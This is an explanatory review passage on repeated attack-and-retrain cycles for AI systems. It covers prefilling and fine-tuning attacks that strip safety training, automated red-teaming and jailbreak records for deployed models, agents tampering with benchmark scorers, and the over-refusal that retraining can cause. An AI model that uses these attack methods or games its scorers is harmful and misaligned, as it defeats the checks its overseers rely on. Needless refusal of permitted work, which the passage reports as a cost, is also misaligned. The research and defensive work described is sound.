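Retraining can make a chatbot over-refuse, which means it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model trained to refuse questions about killing people might also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Similarly, Dinan and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless comments after retraining. This doesn't always happen. Redwood's filter rejected no more harmless sentences than before, and the *SecPO* model kept its performance on ordinary work.

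Even a slight increase in refusals affects many people, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a repair stops ten more of those but also makes the model refuse an extra 0.1% of the rest. The model then refuses about 100 more harmless requests, ten for each additional harmful request it stops. Tests made up entirely of breaks can't detect these extra refusals.

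### Conflicts between separate fixes

When a developer makes many small repairs, they may also interfere with one another. Ribeiro and Lundberg measured this on two tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. They used existing test suites divided into topics, and counted a topic as failing when the model got more than 20% of it wrong. At the start, 22 of the 53 question topics and 11 of the 39 sentiment topics failed.

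Researchers repaired up to six topics per task in two ways. One used 50 examples per topic from fixed templates. The other used their own loop of testing and repair, which took about three or four rounds per topic and produced a similar number of examples. The template repairs often broke topics that had been passing, while the loop hardly ever did. Retraining on data from the loop's first round alone also tended to break other topics, so much of the loop's benefit came from testing again and correcting the damage.

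The two methods differed more on a separate set of question pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The original model got 44.4% of these pairs right, compared with 32.9% after the template repairs and 53.8% after the loop. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by less than one percentage point.

Khani and Ribeiro later found damage that those tests had missed. They reused data from the earlier paper, which Ribeiro had co-written, for behaviours that paper had reported as fixed. They trained one model on the examples for a single rule and another on the examples for that rule plus a second rule. They then generated new sentences to which the first rule applied and labeled by hand 50 on which the two models disagreed. Khani and Ribeiro also developed CoDev, the second method in the table.

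| Rules combined | Source of the examples | Broken by the second rule | Fixed by the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Ribeiro and Lundberg's loop | 24 | 2 |
| Conflicting | CoDev | 7 | 5 |
| Similar | Ribeiro and Lundberg's loop | 18 | 18 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 | 20 |

(The rows don't add up to 50 because the researchers set aside sentences that were invalid, off topic or unclear.)

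In the conflicting pair, the first rule was that a word means the same as "not" plus its opposite, and the second was that adding a modifier changes a question's meaning. Since "not" is an added word, a model could easily use the second rule where only the first applies.

The researchers looked only at sentences where the models disagreed, and the table omits how often that happened, so the 24 broken sentences don't mean that the second repair ruined half of the first. But with the loop's data, nearly all the clear changes in the conflicting pair were for the worse. Ribeiro and Lundberg had looked for damage in a fixed list of topics and found almost none, while searching for disagreements between versions quickly revealed some. The reliability of a report that a repair had no side effects therefore depends on how the researchers looked for them.

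### Repairs to the first few words

Some repairs change the model so little that most of the old failure remains. These incomplete repairs create no new failure, but they help explain why safety training can be undone later.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two small open chat models, Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 from before safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started each of that version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1%, because the model usually kept refusing after an opening refusal.

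Safety training can therefore look successful if it changes only the opening. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two others:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 80% of the time and, once it has begun, continues 90% of the time, so it gives the harmful answer in 72% of cases. If training cuts the first rate to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate drops to 0.09%, and the model will look safe on almost any ordinary test. But an attacker who can write the opening for the model will still succeed 90% of the time.

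Anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its answer for it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests, and with forty tokens it did so for 57.0%. They also compared models before and after safety training, token by token along harmful answers, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. One reason is that people who write training examples almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Later training scores the model on its own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it rarely penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening.

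The researchers wrote the missing examples themselves and trained Llama 2 on them. Each of the 256 examples paired a harmful request with the start of a harmful answer that switched to a refusal.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for odd strings | 36.5% | 18.4% |
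| Changed settings for choosing words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining worked best against attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which the training examples imitated, but it also helped against the two attacks that the examples did not imitate. In a comparison of answers to ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Those models are from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current language models as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues. In its design, a model assesses the conversation and states a decision before it responds, so safety depends less on a stock refusal phrase.

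### Later training that undoes a repair

Qi and colleagues also tested retention by training their two models further on harmless material and then measuring the share of the 330 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Further training | Llama 2 | Llama 2, first words protected | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | | 1.8% |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
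| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Llama 2 and Gemma looked equally safe before they were trained to summarise chats, but Llama 2 lost much of its safety in that training and Gemma lost almost none. A developer therefore can't tell how long a repair will last by testing the model straight afterwards.

The middle column comes from a training rule that penalises large changes to the model's predictions, most heavily for the first five tokens of an answer. The rule prevented most of the damage, which supports the idea that the protection was concentrated in those tokens. The model learned chat summaries and database queries nearly as well with the rule as without it, but its maths accuracy reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

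Training on deliberately harmful examples eroded safety much faster than harmless training did. With 100 such examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six small updates. The 256 repair examples reduced the safety the model lost during harmless training, but it remained vulnerable to harmful training.

By contrast, BERT kept its earlier improvements when Nie and colleagues added a third round of human-found failures to its training data. That data still included the earlier rounds, whereas the summaries and database queries contained no examples of refusals.

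### Limiting the damage

Mixing old data into each update, often called replay, is the usual protection against forgetting. Ribeiro and Lundberg used equal amounts of new and original data for both of their methods. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within a point of the original, but the template repairs still lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on the pairs with similar wording. Developers can count on replay to protect only the behaviour that the old data covers. Qi and colleagues used a variant in which the model also trained on its own earlier answers to harmless instructions. These answers got four times the weight of the safety examples, which probably helps explain the small loss in quality.

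Majumdar and Chavan propose retesting every stored case before a release, which software engineers call running a regression suite. This can miss close variants of those cases. Khani and Ribeiro's method partly solves this problem. It keeps a small model for each rule, trained only on examples of that rule. After each update, GPT-3 generates new sentences on which the main model and one of the small models disagree, and a person decides which model is right. This takes more human work than rerunning old tests, and it can miss an error that both models make.

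To stop a repair from spreading, a developer can pair each break with a harmless input that looks much like it. The model then can't get both right by reacting to the topic or to a single word. Vidgen and colleagues did this from their second round on. In the battery and skin example, Khani and Ribeiro's method sought out cases that broke the false pattern, and accuracy on the full range of reviews rose to 94.5%. (A more accurate model stood in for the person giving the labels.)

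The labels on such edited examples need careful checking. Alavi simulated a training set of 1,000 examples in which one example kept its old label after an edit changed the right answer. Once the model fitted that example, its accuracy on the worst combination of cues fell to zero. This was an extreme case because the data were otherwise perfect and nothing discouraged the model from fitting every example exactly. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made the model tolerate some mistakes.

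Developers could also retrain less often and fix more each time. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, arguing that every retraining can introduce regressions. It also calculates how often attempts to fix a whole group of related failures must succeed to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 1,000 failures in 20 equal regions, its formula implies that group repairs need fewer rounds on average than single fixes if they succeed at least 1% as often.

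Their calculation assumes that no update undoes earlier learning, which was not true of Llama 2. It also leaves out the harm a broad repair can do if the developer misjudges where a group ends. The model that treated every statement about immigration as neutral had received such a repair, and it took another round of testing to show that the repair covered too much.

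## Repeated attack and repair with automated attackers

With an automated attacker, a developer can attack every version of a system with the same effort and test each repair immediately. *ARES* generated 4,000 attacks on a small chat model in nine hours and repaired the model in another four. The developer can also keep the attacker unchanged, which avoids the distortion in fooling rates that occurs when human attackers learn or get bored.

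An automated attacker may try a narrower range of attacks than people do, because its instructions, training and rewards limit what it tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people found failures that an automated search had missed. A failed re-attack therefore shows only that one attacker found no failures within its budget.

Several of the loops below repair ordinary software or marking schemes instead of a language model. They are useful because the researchers attacked again after the repair and often ran independent tests. But patching code differs from retraining a model, so the results only partly apply to retraining.

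### A repair that left little to find

*ARES* builds each attack from a harmful topic, an invented identity for the person asking, a task and a justification, favouring parts that have worked before. Its repair first corrects the reward model, which scores the chat model's replies during training, because high scores for harmful replies would teach the chat model to keep producing them. The chat model then trains on the corrected scores. After one repair, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%.

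That is a fifteenfold fall, but the attacks came from a fixed list of ingredients that the repaired model had just trained against. On four existing collections of harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell by factors of 5 to 18, so the repair extended well beyond the attacks that prompted it. But nobody rewrote those requests to beat the new model, and the system tests only single messages.

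The paper argues that removing the last failures would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. Wrong refusals had already risen from 7% to 10%. They reached 19% in a version trained without the examples meant to prevent them, while the share of safe replies on one test rose only from 97% to 99%. These results support the argument for the model tested, which has 1.7 billion weights, but a larger model might distinguish the ambiguous cases better.

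### Re-attacks that got through

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten benchmarks for AI agents with BenchJack, a program that looks for ways to earn a high score without doing the tasks, such as tampering with results before the scoring software reads them. It earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. A coding agent then patched each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them, so rerunning only the old exploits would have overstated how well the patches worked.

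In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repaired rubrics, the lists of criteria used to mark a model's answers. They used the marks to train a model on medical tasks. An attacking model wrote answers that were as useless as possible but still scored well, for instance by naming every expected topic and saying nothing specific about any. The researchers repaired the rubrics by adding criteria that such answers failed. After the first repair during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

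That count makes the repairs look almost worthless because it doesn't show how much each exploit gained. In the checks before training, the attacker won unless an honest answer beat the useless one by at least 0.20 out of 1, so the attacker could lose most of its advantage and still win. Across 2,796 rubrics rewritten at that stage, the useless answer's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

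Part of this fall was guaranteed, because the system kept a rewrite only if it reduced the lead in a new test. A lead of 0.01 also means that a useless answer still scored about as well as an honest one. Scores on 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians are better evidence that the repairs helped. A model trained with the attacker in the loop scored 0.533, compared with 0.506 for one trained without it. The gain was small, and the attacker still won most of its re-attacks.

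*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more lopsided result. AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software in five environments, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, the attacker could read each patch. It also won if the repair stopped the program from building or working properly, so some of the 115 wins may reflect botched repairs rather than successful attacks.

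The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. Separate tests better indicate how often this happens. In 92 of 524 test periods (18%), a different exploit worked after the defender had stopped the first one. Those periods include half-finished repairs, so 18% is not the failure rate of final patches.

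### Why a flat rate can hide progress

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) defined a win more strictly. The attacker had to produce a different exploit for the same flaw and show that it worked on the patched program. An automatic check ruled out exact repeats, but nobody checked that every new exploit was different in substance. The attacker found a new working exploit after the first patch for 41 of 101 known flaws in real software. Each new exploit led to another repair, for up to four rounds.

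| Round | Programs attacked | Attacker found a new exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

Of the 99 programs attacked, 95 reached a round in which the attacker found nothing. The attacker was still finding exploits in the other four when the rounds ran out. The rate does not fall from round to round, but a program went on to the next round only if the attacker had just broken it, so the later rows contain the programs that were hardest to secure.

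The researchers also wrote exploits by hand and kept them out of the loop. The loop's patches blocked on average 84.7% of the handwritten exploits that the official patches for the flaws block, compared with 78.1% for a single repair made without any attack. Of the exploits that the official patches had missed, the loop's patches blocked 62.5% and the single repair blocked 42.1%. The repeated attacks therefore led to repairs that blocked more than the attacker's own exploits.

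### Loops that stop too soon

A flaw can remain open after a round in which the attacker finds no new exploit. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' study, 76 of the 101 programs resisted every handwritten exploit that the official patch blocks. Three others never received an acceptable patch. The remaining 22 had accepted patches, but at least one of the handwritten exploits still worked on each. The automated attacker was still succeeding in the last round on at most four programs, so for at least 18 of those 22, the loop ended because the attacker found nothing.

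Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They used Gemini 3 Flash both to attack scoring software and to repair it. A task counted as robust if the attacker failed three times in a row. They varied whether the attacker could read the scoring code and whether repairs made on one task spread to others. They then tested the resulting software with attacks written by two stronger models. The table covers one task from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips.

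| Loop | How it ended | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate | Claude Opus 4.7's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 76% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs not shared | Declared robust in round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Code hidden, repairs shared | Declared robust in round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Code visible, repairs not shared | Declared robust in round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Code visible, repairs shared | Attacker still finding exploits after 14 rounds | 0% | 0% |

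The loop that never finished stopped every attack by both outside models. Its own attacker kept succeeding because it could read the scoring code and find exploits that the others missed. The loop that finished first gave no protection against Claude Opus 4.7. Whether a loop's own attacker still succeeds is therefore a poor guide to how well the system resists other attackers.

The zeros only cover attacks that weren't adapted to the repairs, because the outside models wrote their attacks once and the researchers replayed them against each repaired version. The loop in the last row had also produced a scorer that rejected every legitimate solution, because the researchers had checked its repairs against only one correct answer. Before the final test, they had the repair model relax two of the scorer's checks. At round 5, over-strict checks had provided most of the protection, and relaxing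 them raised Gemini's success rate from 0% to 61%. By round 8, the protection no longer depended on them.

Results were weaker on a more varied set of 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents' use of a computer's command line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% with exploits it devised itself, but only from 50% to 39% when the researchers gave it exploit ideas from people. Zhong and colleagues say that some human exploits need creative leaps that their agents miss. The share of legitimate solutions that the scorers accepted also fell after the repairs, from 76% to 65%.

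### Attackers that lose variety

An attacker's attempts can become less varied as attack and repair repeat. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), one language model learned to attack another over 12 rounds, and the defender trained on the successful attacks. The attacker was rewarded only for success. In all three runs, its attempts at the same harmful goal became 37% to 39% less varied, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Meanwhile, the success rate of its first attempts against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

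Longer texts explain part of the lost variety. Among attacks of similar length, variety still fell by about 30%, with a wide margin of error. The narrowing also differed between runs. In one run, a single type of attack made up 79% of the successes by the end, while in another no type made up more than a third.

Tava's attackers were still succeeding when training stopped, so the study doesn't include a loop that wrongly looked finished. An invented example shows how one could arise. Suppose that ten styles of attack each work half the time, and that an attacker has narrowed its range until it uses one style for 91 of every 100 attempts and each of the other nine once. Retraining then blocks only the most-used style.

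| Attacker | Success rate before repair | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 50% | 4.5% |
| Equal use of all ten styles | 50% | 45% |

The narrowed attacker's success rate falls about as steeply as the discovery rate did in *ARES*, although nine of the ten styles still work as well as before. ARES limits how much weight any one ingredient can gain, to avoid this problem. An attacker that keeps training may recover by switching styles, but only if it still tries the other styles often enough to learn that they work.

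OpenAI saw the same narrowing while developing the attacker in *GPT-Red*. Early versions trained against a single defender often settled on one class of attack. The researchers then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

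### New attackers against a finished defence

The board game Go should suit this kind of loop, because its rules are fixed and nobody can dispute who won. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to protect KataGo: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, training on positions constructed by hand, and a different network design.

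Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy. The new failures were close to the old ones, in a region that retraining had only partly covered, but testing with a saved copy of an old attacker would have missed them.

OpenAI's loop was much larger. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning. During the self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped as defenders learned to resist one strategy and recovered as it found another. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection.

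When used again, this time against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the automated attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. This was a real repeat attack because the attacker could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on attacks from this attacker.

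GPT-5.6 was less resistant to other unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, as well as on whole categories of task they had kept out of training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, although some apparent failures may be grading errors.

The evidence on human attackers is thinner. Every stored attack from the contest failed against GPT-5.6, once an inspection had corrected one grading error. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them. The automated re-attack also came from the system that had supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks, and that system had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. By contrast, the attackers that broke the Go defences had trained against the finished versions, as had the attacker that Guo and colleagues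 used against GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5.6 strongly resisted a skilled attacker that it had trained against, but its resistance to one newly trained against it is unknown.

### What separates convergence from endless repair

BenchJack's results depended largely on how each benchmark was built. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of patching on the four of ten benchmarks whose first patches had held up best. By the end, exploits worked on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and on no tasks in two of them. These four had features such as a strong separation between the agent and the scoring software. In some of the others, the agent ran in the same process as the scorer, so it could still interfere by another route after each patch, and only a redesign would fix that. Because Wang and colleagues chose the four after seeing the first results, repeated patching looks more reliable than it would have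 been on all ten.

One of Iranmanesh and colleagues' cases shows the same contrast between blocking an example and correcting a rule. A program for unpacking archives was meant to write files only inside a chosen folder. Its 2016 patch stopped the reported exploit by checking that the destination began with the folder's name, but a neighbouring folder with a longer name that began the same way could still pass. More than nine years later, the developers enforced the intended boundary by comparing complete folder names.

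Retraining mostly supplies more examples, and the model may not learn the boundary from them. Some repairs instead change the system's structure, as when Dinan and colleagues let their filter read the earlier turns of a conversation. Some failures can't be repaired without such a change. For example, one Terminal Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely, but the scorer can't distinguish secure erasure from ordinary deletion, and more rounds of attack would not fix the scorer.

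Repairs also work better when the set of possible inputs is limited, mainly if one repair can cover much of that set. All the KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues repaired share the same basic scorer, so a repair made on one task could protect the others. The final scorer for the task they tested combined repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself. Terminal Bench tasks have more varied tests, and repairs there achieved less. Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, but it has far too many positions to train on one by one, and the defences of Go programs still failed.

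These comparisons involve different systems, so other differences may explain some of the contrast. The evidence for using a stronger, more varied attacker is more direct, because Zhong and colleagues changed what their attacker could see while keeping the same models. When repairs were not shared, those made against an attacker without access to the scoring code gave no protection against Claude Opus 4.7, while those made against an attacker with access gave complete protection from its stored attacks. A chatbot's developer can't reduce the possible inputs to a short list, but can give the attacker more information than a real one would have and train a new attacker against the finished model before ending the loop.

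## The record of deployed language models

Released AI products go through the find-and-retrain loop on a far larger scale than any experiment. In the record from 2025 and 2026, the effort needed to break successive models rose steeply for the best-defended topics, but no model has clearly become unbreakable.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. They look for jailbreaks that get forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

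Davies (2025), in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI had broken every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, adds that both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. The expert used an already public attack on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model.

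Ten minutes was therefore the time it took to find and apply a known trick, while seven hours was the time it took to discover a new one. Blocking every public attack on the older model would have raised its time even if undiscovered failures had stayed just as common. AISI also doesn't name the two models, so they may come from different companies, and companies differ a great deal.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
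|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, different topics | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The last row shows why reports about the same model can conflict. A company may truthfully describe strong protection against biological misuse while users post the model's harmful replies on other topics. AISI notes that companies sometimes build a filter for only one category of request, and that topics with few legitimate uses are probably easier to defend.

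Newer models are also more capable, which might by itself make them harder to trick. AISI checked this by comparing models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions with their resistance to attacks from a large public contest. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies saw a slight rise in resistance with capability, but nothing close to the fortyfold difference in the time taken to break models, and credits that difference to companies' deliberate investment. Such investment includes separate filters as well as retraining.

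### Several rounds against one product

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, describes repeated rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. In every round, AISI found, often within hours, universal jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

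AISI found a break in every round, whereas most of the automated loops that repaired ordinary software ended with no break found. Breaks may still have become harder to find, but OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took. "Within hours" also can't be compared with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the topic was different and AISI could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitored replies, neither of which ordinary attackers can see.

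OpenAI also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when the best jailbreak was used, almost the same as without it. With the jailbreak, it completed 10.0% under the safeguards in place at the time and none after further repairs. The repairs therefore stopped that attack, but the result doesn't show how many others remained.

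The strongest candidate for an unbreakable model came two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which included that the jailbroken model still be competent at the forbidden task. OpenAI also reran known hacking jailbreaks, and none produced a working exploit that counted on its benchmark. Systematic variations on established attacks failed too.

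But OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added defences against these and kept testing. The earlier repairs had not covered every kind of failure, but they had held and seemed to cover close variants, which is more than many of the experiments with smaller models achieved.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen for dangerous requests and replies, especially those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited people to attack an early version over two months. AISI counted one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming of the classifiers.

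AISI then broke the classifiers with an automated method, which it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against them. The same method also beat the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, without a human-written attack to start from.

One success in 3,700 hours is a very low rate, but it applies only to the people who took part. AISI's experts needed about seven hours to break the harder of their two models, though that may have been a different system from the one tested for 3,700 hours.

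Anthropic has since redesigned the filters. The original system judged requests and replies separately, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* traces part of its weakness to that separation. The new filter reads each reply together with the request that led to it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up paper from January 2026, human attackers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than against Anthropic's version of the older design.

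That comparison is more informative than most before-and-after figures because it measures discoveries per attempt against each of two designs. The gain required more computation and came from giving the filter more information, as Dinan and colleagues did when they let theirs read earlier turns of a conversation. The gain is therefore evidence for redesigning a defence, and only indirectly for retraining on breaks.

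### Prompt-injection contests

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, people kept finding successful attacks on every model as they made more attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, has turned 1,810 attacks from its events in early 2026 into a fixed test. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds against GPT-5.6, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra, tested with safeguards on.

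OpenAI's internal test showed a much larger improvement than Gray Swan's. The share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's test. The two tests count attempts differently, but this can't explain most of the gap. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply that the success rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or by a factor of three and a half.

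One likely reason for the difference is that the internal test came from *GPT-Red*, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to generate training attacks, while Gray Swan's came from a public contest. Training against one attacker still seems to have helped against others, though less. GPT-5.6 had earlier resisted every stored attack from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, so results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose and how often they try them.

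### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, but Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had quickly got around them. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer that evening.

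Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduces Anthropic's statement on his blog. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It called the technique narrow and still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos.

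Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the White House's report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. She said Fable 5 refused one request and then complied with another that had much the same purpose, finding and fixing bugs. She called this "the model working as intended". She argued that defenders make such requests every day and that a model that refused them would be worse at repairing software.

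Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames the order on a different jailbreak, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a few days earlier. This doesn't match Anthropic's or Moussouris's account. Axios, which Willison quotes, reported that one way to resolve the dispute was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, but added that this might not be achievable.

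The episode is poor evidence of how often Fable 5 failed, because the people who examined it disagreed about whether it was a failure. It also shows that some failures can't be fully repaired without refusing legitimate requests. More rounds of attack would not change this, because the harmful and legitimate requests call for nearly the same work.

### Old attacks and new ones

Hall works for 0DIN, a bug-bounty program that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a product for testing models against known attacks. 0DIN reruns its whole catalogue of jailbreaks whenever a new model comes out. It counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't include the size of the catalogue. The Fable 5 test also ended early when Anthropic suspended access.

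Even with a complete test, such a count would mainly measure whether old fixes still hold and how widely they apply. 0DIN's researchers disclose what they find, so developers may have trained on some of the same jailbreaks. Suppose a catalogue holds 200 working tricks and a developer blocks 190 of them one by one. The count falls by 95%, but someone looking for a new trick may succeed as quickly as before. Testers have to search for new tricks to measure how easily they can be found.

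*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did search again, using automated attackers and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the reply harmful. In one kind of attack, another language model kept revising its prompts based on the target's replies, while in the other it tried only once to persuade the target. The table also covers Fable 5.1, which Franco tested some months after the other two.

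| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of repeated revision | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of a single attempt to persuade | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of repeated revision, where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success of persuasion, where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, 0DIN's count fell by 88%, but the combined success rate of Franco's two kinds of attack fell by only 53%, from 5.76% to 2.72%. Much of that drop came from attempts where Fable 5 returned no reply. Where the models did reply, repeatedly revising a request still worked, and almost equally well on both. Well-known disguises that didn't adapt to the model, such as encoding a request, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

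Most successes came early. In the repeated-revision attacks, which had at most three steps, the first step produced 52% of the successes against Fable 5 and 54% of those against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that further steps help attackers little. That may be true for his attackers, but three steps is a short search, and the success rates in *Adaptive Adversaries* were still rising after fifteen attempts.

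These quick successes are consistent with AISI's times of several hours, because Franco needed only one harmful reply to one request, whereas AISI needed a method that worked across many requests. Franco also didn't model the filters and monitoring that companies add to their products, which would lower the success rates.

Among deployed models on record, Fable 5.1 is the closest example of failures moving from one area to another between releases. When attackers repeatedly revised their attacks, their success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, but their success rate on criminal and economic requests rose from 2.9% to 11.3%. A single attempt to persuade the model, which almost never worked on Fable 5, was nearly as effective as repeated revision on Fable 5.1.

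However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for some of the increase, and has not repeated the Fable 5 test with that attacker. A stronger attacker alone would not explain why child safety improved. Franco considers the evidence stronger for the direction of the overall change than for its size. The comparison also can't show whether retraining on breaks caused the new weaknesses, since Anthropic may have changed many other things between the two versions.

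### What changed besides the training

A product can become harder to break even if its model does not. Willison quotes results for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, on about 600 prompt-injection scenarios. With added safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 89% of attacks and the older Sonnet 3.7 stopped 88%. Without them, the figures were 71% and 74%. Testing only the finished products would have shown a small improvement and hidden the model's slight decline.

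OpenAI reported a similar case with GPT-5.6. On the most severe biological requests, the model alone gave safe replies 94.3% of the time, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also added filters that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and described its overall safeguards as its most robust yet. GPT-5.6 was much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions, so the small drop in safe replies may have come from making the model more useful.

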